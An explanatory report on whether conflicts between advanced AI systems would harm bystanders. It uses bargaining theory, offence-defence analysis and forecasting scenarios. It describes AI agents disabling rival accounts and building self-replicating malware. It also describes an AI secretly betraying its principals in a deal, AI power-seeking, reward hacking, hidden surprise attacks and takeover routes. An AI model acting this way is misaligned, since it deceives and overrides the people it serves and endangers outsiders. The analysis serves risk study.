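# Would a Conflict Between Advanced AI Systems Endanger Bystanders, and Does a Power Gap Between Them Change the Outcome?

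## What counts as a conflict between AI systems, and who are the bystanders?

AI systems increasingly act for different people in the same settings. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that groups of AI agents already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to commanders in battle, and they expect such agents to spread into energy management, transport and other critical infrastructure. Some of these systems will have incompatible goals. If one uses force to stop another, people with no part in the conflict may get hurt, and writers on AI risk disagree about how badly.

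Suppose two AI systems each want all of a large data centre that also stores a hospital's patient records. On one view, the fight drags on. Each system locks the other out, deletes its files and cuts its power, and the hospital loses its records whichever wins. On the opposing view, the stronger system finds a weak point, shuts its rival down within minutes and leaves the hospital's machines alone. Similarly, Stuxnet, a hostile computer program, disabled Iranian uranium centrifuges almost unnoticed. The likelier outcome may depend on how unequal the two systems are. What the winner then does with the data centre also matters to the hospital.

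### Agents, conflict and power

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting on computers or other equipment. A model that answers questions about tax law becomes an agent when its user gives it a bank login and asks it to file the return. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, worries about systems that make and carry out plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the border between agents and other AI systems is not always clear. They use the term "principal" for the person or group an agent acts for. Because software is easy to copy, one side in a conflict may consist of a single agent or thousands of instances of it.

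In this report, a conflict occurs when two or more AI systems use resources to damage, disable or coerce one another. Competition alone does not count. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its owner can choose later. This hinders other assistants but does not attack them. An assistant that broke into a rival's account and cancelled its bookings would have started a small conflict.

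Hammond and colleagues use the word "conflict" more broadly. They apply it when parties whose interests partly clash and partly agree reach any outcome off the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. War and lawsuits usually fit this definition, and so does overfishing. One of their examples is the GovSim experiment, in which Piatti and co-workers had 15 language models share a fishing lake, a common pasture and a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models sustained the resource in only 54% of cases. The agents all ended up worse off than they needed to be, so the result is a conflict in the broad sense, even though no agent had to attack another.

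One reason to prefer the narrower sense when the question is about outsiders is that the broad definition measures an outcome only by the preferences of the parties to the conflict, and a bystander is not a party. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton calls a conflict costly when there is another outcome that all the agents involved would have preferred. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with human-level ability across most fields.) He then points out that a fight between AI systems can be costly to humans without being costly to the systems.

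The other reason concerns very unequal fights. If a strong system disables a weak one without any loss to itself, there may be no outcome that both would have preferred, because any improvement for the loser would take something from the winner. The result is then on the Pareto frontier, so the broad definition does not count it as a conflict. Clifton thinks fights with no loss to one side are unlikely. But a quick victory with little loss to the winner comes close, and the dispute about power gaps centers on that case.

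AI systems can also hurt outsiders without any conflict. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull to the left. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the same models without the special training. A patient in that ambulance would be harmed by a mix-up between systems with the same goal. Outsiders can also be harmed when AI systems get along. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, at drivers' expense. Harm from conflict therefore has to be judged against the harm that AI systems cause without it.

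Power here means a system's ability to prevail in a conflict. It depends on skill, computing resources, access to other systems, and allies. Carlsmith gives a longer list of things that could help an AI system gain power over humans. Most of them would also help against another AI system, including secrecy, hacking, money, automated factories and weapons, human workers it can pay or persuade, and close coordination among its own copies. He stresses that how well any of these works depends on the opposition. A system that is a brilliant hacker by today's standards may still fail against the defences of its own time, and one that outperforms the best individual workers may not outperform the best organisations using the best technology.

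The power gap is the difference in power between the sides. Two sides are evenly matched when their power is so similar that neither can count on winning. In a one-sided contest, the stronger side disables the weaker before it can resist effectively. Each side's power includes its hardware and allies, so comparing two models in a laboratory may misjudge the gap badly. The gap can also change quickly. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts of AI development, illustrates both points. In November 2027, an escaped system named Agent-4 is the better hacker, while its American rival Elara-3 has far more computing hardware. By December, the American side has narrowly retaken the lead and would probably win an all-out fight.

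### Three settings for a fight

A bystander is a person, organisation or machine that belongs to neither side of a conflict but can be harmed by it. Who belongs to a side depends on why the systems are fighting, and there are three settings to distinguish.

In one kind of conflict, AI systems fight on behalf of states. Parts of this already exist. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites reports of autonomous weapons in the wars in Libya and Ukraine, though it finds no evidence so far that AI systems have pushed humanity's decisions towards war. Hammond and colleagues add that Palantir has built military planning tools on language models, and that the US Department of Defense has been evaluating such models for similar work. The bystanders are the same as in any war: civilians in the countries at war, people in neutral countries, and businesses whose networks carry an attack to another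 target. AI also adds some new targets. In the AI Futures Project scenario, an Iranian drone swarm strikes an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, a country with no stated part in the conflict.

In another setting, agents with different private owners clash over something they share, such as a server, a market or a communication network. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* described agents built on Anthropic's AI model Claude that killed processes, disabled rival accounts and built self-replicating malware. Such clashes can happen without anyone intending them. The bystanders are the other users of the shared resource and the firm that runs it, who may not know that two customers' agents are in conflict.

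Private owners might also want a fight. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers a world in which developers can make AI systems do what their controllers intend, so the danger comes from the controllers. It lists drone or missile attacks on rival systems' data centres, and on the individuals who control those systems, as one possible route to a takeover. This is the least effective method on its list, but the one that would most obviously hurt people nearby.

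In the remaining setting, systems pursue goals that nobody gave them. Carlsmith expects that AI systems that seek power in unintended ways would compete with humans and with each other. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 international experts (a survey in which experts revise their answers after seeing those of others), names two ways such goals can arise during development. One is reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. The other is goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere.

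The experts in that study disagreed about whether the goals are really the system's own. One attributed the harm to human values imprinted into the model. Another considered an agent that writes itself a checklist for a job, such as moving a database, and then causes damage by pursuing one of the items. That expert still counted the item as the AI's goal, and as one that conflicts with a human goal. The second view is more useful for a bystander, because a person whose records are deleted is harmed whether or not the machine wants anything in a deeper sense, and a stray checklist item is enough to bring two agents into conflict.

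When both sides pursue goals of this kind, nearly everybody is a bystander, including the developers. The distinction between the settings can also break down during a war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) hypothesizes that states under pressure, especially if they expect an advantage from moving first, will rush capable agents into military command, logistics and intelligence with less concern for safety. A system that begins as a state's weapon could then turn out to have its own aims. The paper also gives the counterargument that commanders may become more wary of unpredictable systems, and slower to use them, because failure in war has such severe consequences.

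A system's own users can be among those harmed in all three settings. The simplest reason is that an agent runs on somebody's computers with somebody's passwords, and a rival trying to stop it will attack those. Users may also not know that their agent is in a conflict. Someone who orders an attack is a party to the conflict, but someone who only asked for a tidy database is as much a bystander as any stranger if the agent ends up fighting another system over disk space. An agent may also betray its users in a deal with its rival. In the AI Futures Project scenario, the Chinese leadership relies on a system called Deep-2, which secretly bargains with its American rival over the division of outer space. The leadership loses power in the decades that follow and learns too late that Deep-2 betrayed it.

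### Four ways a bystander can be hurt

The harm can reach outsiders by four routes, which need separate treatment because a power gap may affect each of them differently.

- Spillover is harm to bystanders that the attacker did not seek. One system releases a hostile program against a rival, the program also copies itself onto a clinic's computers, and the clinic has to send its patients home.
- Loss of shared infrastructure happens when a fight disables something on which outsiders depend. A system cuts the electricity supply of a region to switch off its rival's data centre, and every home on the same grid goes dark. The attacker may not have sought this harm either. The difference from the clinic is that nothing has touched the householders' own property, so no precaution on their own computers would have helped them.
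- Deliberate use as hostage or cover means that one side gains from putting bystanders in danger. In the AI Futures Project scenario Agent-4 and Deep-2 build up conventional and biological weapons, knowing that Elara-3 wants to avoid mass death, and so win a larger share in the settlement than their strength would justify. Agent-4 has earlier taken cover by copying itself to cryptocurrency-mining farms and regional cloud services around the world, where anyone who wanted to destroy every copy would have to break into the machines of strangers.
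- Treatment by the winner afterwards covers whatever the victor, or the parties to a settlement, do to everyone else once the fighting stops. Carlsmith compares the human position with that of chimpanzees: no single human institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in what humans do with it.

The last route can occur without a violent fight, or even one that anyone notices, and without a single winner. The settlement in the AI Futures Project story shuts down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing hardware for some months, which throws the economy into disarray, and it leaves humanity a quarter of outer space. Humans sign the public part of the treaty, but few know about the private part.

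### Some terms from computer security

Most fights imagined by writers on this subject would take place at least partly through computers, so readers need a few technical terms to follow them.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or equipment, or in how someone has set it up, that lets an outsider do things the owner never allowed. Popular software runs on millions of machines, and a flaw in it exposes all of them, so an attacker who has found a way into a rival's system has often found a way into many bystanders' systems too.

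A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. It typically enters a computer through a vulnerability, then looks for others it can reach from there. The payload is the part of a hostile program that does the intended damage, such as deleting files or changing a setting. A worm can infect a hundred thousand computers while its payload stays idle on all but one, because its author programmed it to act only where it finds certain equipment. A worm with no payload can still bring down a network because so many copies are sending themselves at once. Counting the machines a worm has reached is therefore not enough to tell how much it has hurt bystanders.

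An industrial controller is a small, sturdy computer that runs physical equipment in waterworks, power stations and factories. It reads sensors, such as a thermometer or a speed gauge, and switches motors, valves and pumps on and off according to a stored program. An attacker who can rewrite the program can make a pump run until it breaks or keep a valve shut while the pressure rises, damaging the machinery and endangering the people who work beside it.

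## Would advanced AI systems fight each other at all?

A system that attacks a rival uses computing time on the attack, may reveal its methods to observers, and may lose everything it has. Two systems able to foresee this might prefer to divide whatever they both want. People outside the fight have a stake in whether they would manage it. *The polarity problem* describes how humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of long, indecisive warfare between powerful AI systems, even if many of the systems have goals that suit humans.

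### The case for expecting war

The pessimistic argument starts with a maximiser, a system whose only goal is to get as much as possible of one thing. The usual toy example is a machine that wants to turn the universe into paperclips. If another machine wants to turn it into pencils, each loses every planet that the other converts, so each has a reason to destroy the other. The same is true of two paperclip machines that want different colours. A developer who replaces a system with a version whose goal is slightly different therefore creates a rival to the old one, and the number of rivals could grow with every release. A system that waits gains power but also faces more competitors, so a weak one that is falling behind might attack early even if it would probably lose.

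Maximisers would still share an interest in stopping humans from switching them all off, so they could cooperate until that danger had passed. The argument against this uses a payoff matrix for two systems that can either attack each other or wait and grow. The numbers are invented and are most naturally read as each system's percentage chance of ending up in control.

| | B attacks | B waits |
|---|---|---|
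| **A attacks** | A 20, B 20 | A 51, B 10 |
| **A waits** | A 10, B 51 | A 50, B 50 |

If B attacks, A gets 20 by attacking and 10 by waiting. If B waits, A gets 51 by attacking and 50 by waiting. Attacking is better for A whatever B does, so it is A's dominant strategy. The game is symmetrical, so the same is true for B. Both attack and get 20 each, when they could have had 50 each by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

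The conclusion changes if the payoff for a successful first strike drops from 51 to 49, because A then does better by waiting if B waits. Mutual waiting becomes stable, since neither system gains by attacking alone. Mutual attack is stable too, since a system that expects an attack gets 20 by attacking and only 10 by waiting. A's best choice now depends on how likely it thinks B is to wait. With a first-strike payoff of 49, A should wait only if it is more than 91% sure that B will. With a payoff of 30, it needs to be only about 33% sure. The argument therefore requires surprise attacks to have a high payoff. Whether they do depends on the technology and can't be determined from the matrix.

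There are other reasons advanced AI systems might fight. Human rivals often rely on courts or police to punish cheating, but the only body strong enough to police two such systems might be another AI system that wants both of them gone. A slow-growing system has reason to attack a fast-growing one before falling too far behind. If one system's plan requires humans dead and its rival's requires them alive, the two cannot postpone their conflict until humanity is out of the way. And a system that wants humans' trust can earn it by informing on its rivals.

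All of this applies to systems with unlimited goals. An agent that only has to file one tax return has no use for unlimited resources. It might still fight over disk space, but it would have little reason to hunt down every possible competitor.

### Why rivals usually have a deal to make

Political scientists have long asked why countries go to war when war is so destructive. Fearon (1995) points out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that both sides would be better off agreeing on the final outcome in advance and skipping the fighting. To explain a war between rational opponents, one has to show what kept them from a deal that both would have preferred, not just that each hoped to gain from fighting.

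Fearon models war as a gamble in which both sides lose something by fighting, whoever wins. Suppose A and B both want a stake worth 100, such as a hundred racks of processors. If they fight, the winner takes everything, A wins with probability 0.7, and each side loses 10 whoever wins. On average, war is worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 to A and 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 to B. A prefers any split that gives it more than 60 to a fight, and B prefers any split that gives A less than 80, so both prefer any split that gives A between 60 and 80. In general, if p is A's chance of winning and cA and cB are the two sides' losses from fighting as shares of the stake, this bargaining range for A's share runs from p − cA to p + cB.

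The width of the range equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting, and A's chance of winning only determines where the range lies. A power gap therefore changes the terms of a deal but doesn't rule one out. If A's chance rises to 0.95, war is worth 85 to A and −5 to B, so B would rather give up everything than fight. Small losses from fighting are a greater concern than a power gap. If each side would lose only 1 by fighting, the range in the original example shrinks to 69–71, and a small misjudgement can leave no deal that both sides would accept. Fearon measures these losses relative to the value of winning, so two systems competing for control of the whole world might treat terrible damage as a small loss. Harm to bystanders encourages a deal only if at least one of the two systems cares about it.

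The result also rests on three assumptions that Fearon considers mild: there is one true chance of victory, even if the sides estimate it differently; neither side would rather toss a coin for the whole stake than take half of it for certain; and the stake can be divided.

The claim that only one goal can win challenges the last two assumptions. A system that counts paperclips one by one can share, because 30% of the universe is worth 30% of the whole to it. Suppose instead that each system values a share at its square, so that half the universe is worth only a quarter of the whole. To match what they expect from war, A would need about 77% of the stake and B about 45%, which together exceed the whole. Both would still do better with a lottery than with a war. If A has a 0.7 probability of winning the whole stake, the lottery is worth 70 to A and 30 to B, with no war losses to subtract. Fearon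 mentions that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

A lottery settles a dispute only if the loser accepts the result. In Clifton's example, two countries draw lots for a holy site, and the loser may still fight after seeing the draw unless something binds it. Powell (2006) therefore argues that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems, in which rivals cannot bind themselves to a deal that one of them will later want to break.

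### How private information prevents a deal

Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or determination and the other does not. Suppose that A knows its chance of winning is 0.7, so it wants at least 60. B has not seen A's best weapon and believes that A's chance is only 0.4. B therefore expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from war and will concede at most 50. No split satisfies both, so they fight, although B would have settled if it had known A's real chance.

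A could tell B about the weapon, but a weak A would make the same claim, so B has no reason to believe it. A could offer proof, but that may destroy the advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders knew much more than Russia's about the quality of the Japanese army. Fearon argues that the Russians would have ignored a mere claim of strength, and that Japan would have hurt its own chances by explaining how it planned to win. An AI system whose strength lies in an undiscovered software vulnerability has the same problem, because a rival that sees the proof can fix the vulnerability.

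A side may risk war even when it knows that it is uncertain about its opponent. Suppose A cannot tell whether war would do 5 or 35 units of damage to B, and thinks the two equally likely. If A demands just under 75, B accepts in either case. If A demands 100, B gives in when the damage would be high and fights when it would be low, and a fight is worth 60 to A. Demanding 100 therefore brings A an average of 80, so A does better by accepting a one-in-two risk of war. Fearon proves for a game of this kind that B changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war by announcing that the damage would be low, since B would say the same thing if it would be high.

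*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* expects estimates of each side's chance of winning to be particularly poor when AI systems are involved. Goldstein is writing about war between AI systems and humans, but several of his reasons also apply to war between AI systems. An AI system's score on a multiple-choice test does not show how likely it is to win a fight. No such fights have happened before, and AI systems often behave unpredictably in conditions unlike those of their training. Goldstein acknowledges that two sides could find victory equally hard to predict and still agree on the odds. He doubts that humans and AI systems would agree, partly because they may analyse evidence in very different ways. Two AI systems with similar training might come closer to agreement, so private information may be less of a danger between them than between either one and humans.

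### When promises are not enough

Rivals that agree about their strength can still fight if one of them is growing. Suppose A and B are competing for resources worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. Both know that A's chance of winning is 0.4 today and will be 0.7 when its new data centre opens. Fighting is therefore worth 50 to B now but will be worth only 20 later, when A will be able to give B just 20 without provoking a war. A would rather let B have 55 permanently and keep 45 than fight today, which is worth only 30 to A. But B knows that A will want to break that promise once the data centre opens, so B will attack now unless A can bind itself to keep it. Fearon stresses that B can have this reason to attack even if it doesn't fear an attack by the stronger A, because it wants to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later.

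A large concession in advance might not prevent a fight. In Fearon's longer version of the game, the two sides divide the stake again in every round. Suppose each round counts nine-tenths as much as the one before, and fighting now is worth 50 a round to B, or 500 over all rounds. If A gives B the entire stake of 100 in the first round and 20 in each later round, B gets 100 + 180 = 280, so it still prefers to fight. If each round counted only half as much as the one before, fighting would be worth 100 and the concession 120, so B would accept. Far-sighted rivals are therefore harder to satisfy with an early concession, which would make peace harder to keep if advanced AI systems plan far ahead. A could still keep the peace by growing less, for example by giving B some of the new machines.

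Goldstein thinks AI development is likely to produce such power shifts, because more data and computing hardware make AI systems more capable, some abilities appear suddenly, and systems may learn to improve themselves. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous, because gradual change leaves time to adjust the deal. But if two rival AI systems improve at the same pace, the balance of power between them doesn't change. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to states and argues that they run a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the period before one of them develops superintelligence.

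Sometimes a deal would itself shift the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, largely because the Finns expected Stalin to use the advantage to demand more. Computing hardware resembles those islands, since whoever gets it becomes stronger in the next dispute. However, Fearon finds that this leads to war only if the smallest possible transfer changes the odds sharply. Two AI systems could trade processors a rack at a time, adjusting as they went. Goldstein's examples, which include a system's right to improve itself and an off-switch, are harder to divide. A system that lets a rival hold its off-switch has very little to bargain with afterwards.

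Surprise attacks create a commitment problem even when neither side is growing stronger. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight, but who would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of retaliation often leads people who deal with each other repeatedly to cooperate, but it doesn't help here because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate.

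In the bargaining model, suppose A and B dispute a stake worth 100, and A wins with probability 0.85 if it strikes first and 0.55 if B does. If war costs each side 10, A will hold back only if it gets at least 75, and B only if it gets at least 35. These demands total 110, more than the whole stake, so no division of it can prevent war. If striking first matters less, and A's chances are 0.75 and 0.65, they need only 65 and 25, and a deal can hold. War becomes unavoidable when who strikes first changes a side's expected winnings by more than the two sides' combined costs.

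Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often caused a war by themselves. In July 1914 European leaders apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks these advantages mostly make other problems worse by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept. He also shows that if attacking only takes fewer resources than defending, the range narrows but neither side gains an incentive to break a deal within it. For that, striking first must also improve the odds of winning. A hacking attack that deleted every copy of a rival AI would improve those odds a great deal, while one that missed backups in a dozen countries would improve them much less and leave an enemy behind.

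The university lecture *The Causes of War* lists the resources needed to keep the peace as a separate reason why rational rivals fight. If A and B each had to spend 15 on guarding against the other, they would have only 70 left to share. A expects 60 from war and B expects 20, so no split of 70 would give both as much as they expect from fighting. AI systems that must watch constantly for break-ins could use up resources in this way.

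### Could AI systems make better deals than humans?

Some propose that rival AI systems could avoid war by merging their goals, which they call a value handshake. For example, a machine that wants red paperclips and one that wants blue paperclips would estimate who would probably win a war. They would then build a successor that makes a mixture reflecting their relative power, such as 70% red and 30% blue, and give it control of their resources. In the worked example, a 70:30 split falls in the middle of the bargaining range. If the successor has the agreed goal, it would not want to break the treaty, and neither original machine would have the power to.

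Critics reply that AI systems could no more guarantee peace by signing a contract than two human superpowers could. Each would keep scheming to take the other's share and would expect the other to do the same. A system's goal may also show only in its behavior, and not exist as a formula that two systems can read, compare and average. Supporters answer that human promises are weak because people can lie about what they want and nobody can inspect their brains to check, whereas software might be able to prove what it intends. They add that a system that could not understand itself would have trouble improving itself.

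That answer makes sense for software that people can read, but today's AI systems come from training rather than a written design, and Goldstein notes that people have little insight into how they will pursue their goals. The merger proposal also tends to leave out the risk to whichever side hands over its hardware first, since that side is exposed until the other follows. Moving the hardware a little at a time would reduce this risk, as with the racks of processors.

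Clifton describes a way for AI systems to inspect each other without revealing all their secrets. Each system makes a copy of itself, and the copies examine each other and report back only what the originals need to reach a bargain. Suppose system A has a secret weapon, and the copies find that it would win a war against system B 70% of the time. The originals can then hold a lottery that A has a 70% chance of winning, without B learning what the weapon is. Both sides must commit in advance to honour the lottery and not to misuse what they learn. If they can do all this, there is in theory always an outcome that avoids the waste of war.

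In some cases, being able to prove their strength is enough to make AI systems reveal it. The strongest systems prove their strength to get better terms, so a system that stays silent is probably not among them. The next strongest then have a reason to prove theirs too, and the same reasoning applies to each weaker group in turn.

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) sets out the conditions under which such work would help. Clifton's essay, part of the same Center on Long-Term Risk sequence, gives several reasons why intelligence alone may not bring peace. Building a more transparent successor takes time, and a system that stops to do it may fall dangerously behind. Early systems may learn to start destructive fights before they learn to inspect one another. Even very advanced systems may be too complex for anyone to easily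 find out how willing they are to fight.

The first two of these reasons apply to a particular stage of AI development, so the danger may be greatest early on, when AI systems can already do serious damage but bargain no better than humans. Hammond and colleagues found in 2025 that many results on credible commitment and mutual transparency were still theoretical. They named developing practical tools for building trust between agents as an important open problem.

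Better promises would not remove every cause of war. Suppose A irrevocably commits to accepting no less than 75, and at the same moment B irrevocably commits to accepting no less than 35. Each demand falls within the bargaining range, but together they come to 110. More credible promises make this worse, because neither side can back down. Clifton suggests adding fallback rules that move both systems to another round of bargaining if their commitments clash, but this only helps if both have thought of it beforehand.

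The ability to make credible commitments also helps extortionists. Hammond and colleagues write that ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays, works better if the criminal can credibly promise to restore the data. They also cite the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, known as Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders were incapacitated. It made the threat of retaliation more believable because there would be little chance to call off the launch.

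Two agents that run on the same model may be able to cooperate even when promises fail, because each might reason that the other will probably make the same choice. Hammond and colleagues note that some decision theorists recommend cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma for this reason. In the payoff matrix, the only likely results would then be 20 each or 50 each, so both agents would wait. This reasoning is controversial, and it doesn't protect an agent against a rival that reasons differently.

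Training could also produce systems with a preference for fighting. Clifton notes that even a mild preference shrinks the range of acceptable deals. A spiteful system counts its rival's losses as partly its own gain, so it has less reason to avoid war. Developers could encourage spite by accident if they select the agents that score best relative to their opponents, since an agent can raise its rank by hurting others more than it hurts itself.

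### Would they keep a fight limited?

Rivals that cannot avoid a fight may still agree to spare some targets. In Goldstein's model, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to hold back too.

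Human armies have often found limits that both sides could recognise without discussing them, such as a coastline or a ban on poison gas. These limits work best when they protect something on each side. An army may spare enemy civilians partly because it has civilians of its own. Goldstein fears that humans and AI systems would lack such common ground.

Two AI systems in conflict would both have data centres, power supplies and backup copies, and they could agree to leave some of these alone. But if they were fighting for their own goals, neither would have civilians, and a rule against killing humans would protect nothing that either side valued, unless it needed people or cared about them. Systems fighting on behalf of states would have a reason to accept such a rule, because those states have cities to lose.

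## Why might a fight between evenly matched systems harm people outside it?

Suppose two AI systems of about equal power have failed to reach a deal and respect no limits on how they fight. Writers who expect this to end badly for everyone else seldom spell out each step, but their argument needs four premises:

1. The fight lasts, because neither side can finish it.
2. Both sides depend on power grids, networks, data centres and chip supply that people also need.
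3. Each side has reason to strike those things.
4. Neither side has enough reason to spare outsiders.

If all four premises are true, people outside the fight could lose their electricity, their savings and perhaps their lives. Premise 1 matters less than the others because even an hour-long fight can do terrible harm if the weapons are destructive enough. The length of the fight mostly affects how much people suffer. Without premises 2 and 3, two systems could fight for years over machines that nobody else uses, without harming bystanders.

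### Can evenly matched systems keep fighting?

Even between equally powerful systems, a fight lasts only if each side can survive an attack and still hit back. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers may be equally good shots, but whoever shoots first ends the fight.

AI systems can copy themselves, which greatly helps them survive. Suppose a system keeps copies at 20 sites, and its rival has a 90% chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the rival has only a 12% chance of destroying all 20. But copies that run on the same software may share a vulnerability, in which case a method that works at one site works at all of them.

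A surviving copy also needs hardware. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) states that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and that building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as usual. A first strike might therefore leave a system with its files intact but very little hardware to run them on.

Seth Herd rejects premise 1 but still expects disaster. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* he imagines a growing number of people who each control an AI system that can improve itself. Eventually one of them tells a system to hide, build self-replicating factories, make itself smarter and prepare a surprise attack. If rivals are watching the surface, the system can build underground or away from Earth. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round, and concludes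 that whoever attacks first without restraint probably wins.

Herd argues that people would die because a side that takes time to find a gentler method may lose to one that doesn't. Showing that the fight would be short does not refute this. His assumption that one surprise attack can deal with every rival is weaker. Having more systems makes an attack more likely, but it also makes it harder for the attacker to find and disable all the others at once. If the attack misses a few, premise 1 may be true after all.

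Another objection to premise 1 comes from biology. Humans and jellyfish sometimes hurt each other, but swimmers keep their distance and nobody tries to exterminate jellyfish. Companies and criminal gangs that threaten one another often look for new markets before they try to destroy a competitor. Destroying a rival tends to get harder and more damaging to the attacker as the fight goes on, because the rival adapts and retaliates. On this view, two AI systems that couldn't defeat each other would soon start avoiding each other. The bargaining model supports this, since heavy losses from fighting leave more room for a deal.

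In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Eli Tyre suggests why evenly matched AI systems might not avoid each other. Human attackers usually want to take something from their victims, but an AI system might attack to prevent future competition, as the paperclip maximisers do. He guesses that wars to the death would be more common between systems with that motive. Swimmers lose nothing by leaving jellyfish alone because jellyfish don't become more capable every few months, as a rival AI system might. Bystanders can also be harmed when rivals avoid all-out war. Gangs, for example, may terrorise a neighbourhood for years without fighting one.

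### What offence dominance means

A technology is offence dominant when attacking takes fewer resources than defending against the attack. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes the offence-defence balance as a comparison of the resources each side must commit to win. On land, the balance has traditionally favoured defence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) cites the rule of thumb that an invading force must be three times the size of the defending force. It adds that the balance can also refer to the extent of the damage.

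The two meanings affect bystanders differently. If a technology makes it easy to win, the fight is short and premise 1 is false. If it makes it easy to do damage but not to win, both sides can keep hurting each other and everyone nearby. Nuclear weapons come close to the second case. As Tyre notes, the threat to retaliate is almost the only defence against a nuclear launch, and missiles on submarines preserve that threat even after a first strike.

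Tyre thinks advanced AI systems in conflict would settle on a technology that is cheap or quiet to develop and that favours either attack or intelligence. To explain what favouring intelligence means, he imagines two systems that each command a fleet of drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other 150, on an invented scale. The less intelligent system would need extra drones to make up for its worse tactics. If a few would be enough, material resources decide the fight. If it would need a vast number, intelligence decides it, and even a small lead in intelligence becomes very dangerous.

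His main argument is that the attacker chooses the kind of fighting. Suppose defence is easier in nine kinds and attack is easier in the tenth. A sensible attacker picks the tenth, so the defender's strength elsewhere does not help. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* makes a similar claim, which it calls the "single domain theorem": if offence wins in one domain, and that domain is enough for a takeover, the whole defence fails. The second condition may not hold. In the First World War, German submarines severely restricted Allied shipping in the Atlantic, but winning there would not necessarily have won Germany the war.

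Tyre reports another objection from a reader, that Russia could choose any method of attack against Ukraine and still failed to defeat it. He is unsure what to make of this, but one of his replies is that aggressors usually want to conquer their targets, which limits what they can do to them. Russia could destroy Ukraine with nuclear weapons, but would then have nothing worth taking. He also suspects that people mostly remember evenly balanced wars, because very unequal ones end quickly or never start. Even if defence had the advantage at first, he expects new inventions to upset the balance, possibly within months, as firearms once did against armoured knights.

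Tyre also speculates that two very capable systems might foresee a whole series of weapons and countermeasures, much as a chess player sees that taking a rook would expose the queen. They could then skip most of the weapons, which would be better for bystanders. This would not help during the early period, when AI systems can do serious damage but cannot see that far ahead.

The balance also depends on who must follow rules. According to *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a defending AI system that obeys its owners must stay within the law, while an attacker can break into servers, manipulate people and spend stolen money. An AI security company would have few legal options outside its clients' computers, and an AI police force could act only in its own state and only after a crime. In return, defenders get benefits such as legal income, public trust and help from the authorities.

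Steven Byrnes's *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* reaches conclusions similar to Herd's. According to Herd, Byrnes focuses on unrestrained attacks by systems that nobody controls, before people have strengthened society and its networks, and sees full nuclear exchanges as the central danger. Herd thinks this is less likely because he expects the first systems to follow orders and their owners to avoid apocalyptic attacks.

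Rules that slow down a defender, such as a ban on entering strangers' computers, also protect the people around it from damage. If unrestrained systems tend to win, each side in an even fight is under pressure to drop these rules, which makes premise 4 more plausible.

### Does attack have the advantage in practice?

Offence dominates in cyber conflict only if attackers can find and use vulnerabilities faster than defenders can repair them or notice the intruder. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that there are already more vulnerabilities than attackers can exploit. AI systems that give attackers more capacity could let them exploit flaws they previously had no time for.

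How much this helps an attacker depends heavily on its speed relative to the defender's. Suppose an attacker must get through five layers of defence, and detection at any layer ends the attempt. If it has a one in two chance of getting through each layer before the defender notices, a single attempt succeeds about 3% of the time, but at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds 96% of the time. If the defender becomes faster and the chance at each layer falls to one in three, the chance that at least one of the 100 attempts succeeds falls to 34%.

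*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) also finds that the chance of a breach is sensitive to the relative speed of attackers and defenders, and says it is hard to predict which side AI will speed up more. AI may not speed up some parts of an attack much, because programs already scan networks automatically, criminals still have to wait for someone to fall for a fraudulent email, and a hard drive encrypts no faster when an AI system gives the command. The limited role of cyber attacks in Russia's invasion of Ukraine is some evidence that attackers have less of an advantage than many people believed.

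Some targets may be easier to attack than others. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that web browsers such as Chrome receive frequent updates, while the software in critical infrastructure may go without repairs for years or even decades. Some of these systems can never stop running, and others use software whose developer has gone out of business. Two AI systems could therefore be well protected against each other while the power station they both rely on is an easy target, which would push the fight towards infrastructure that people need.

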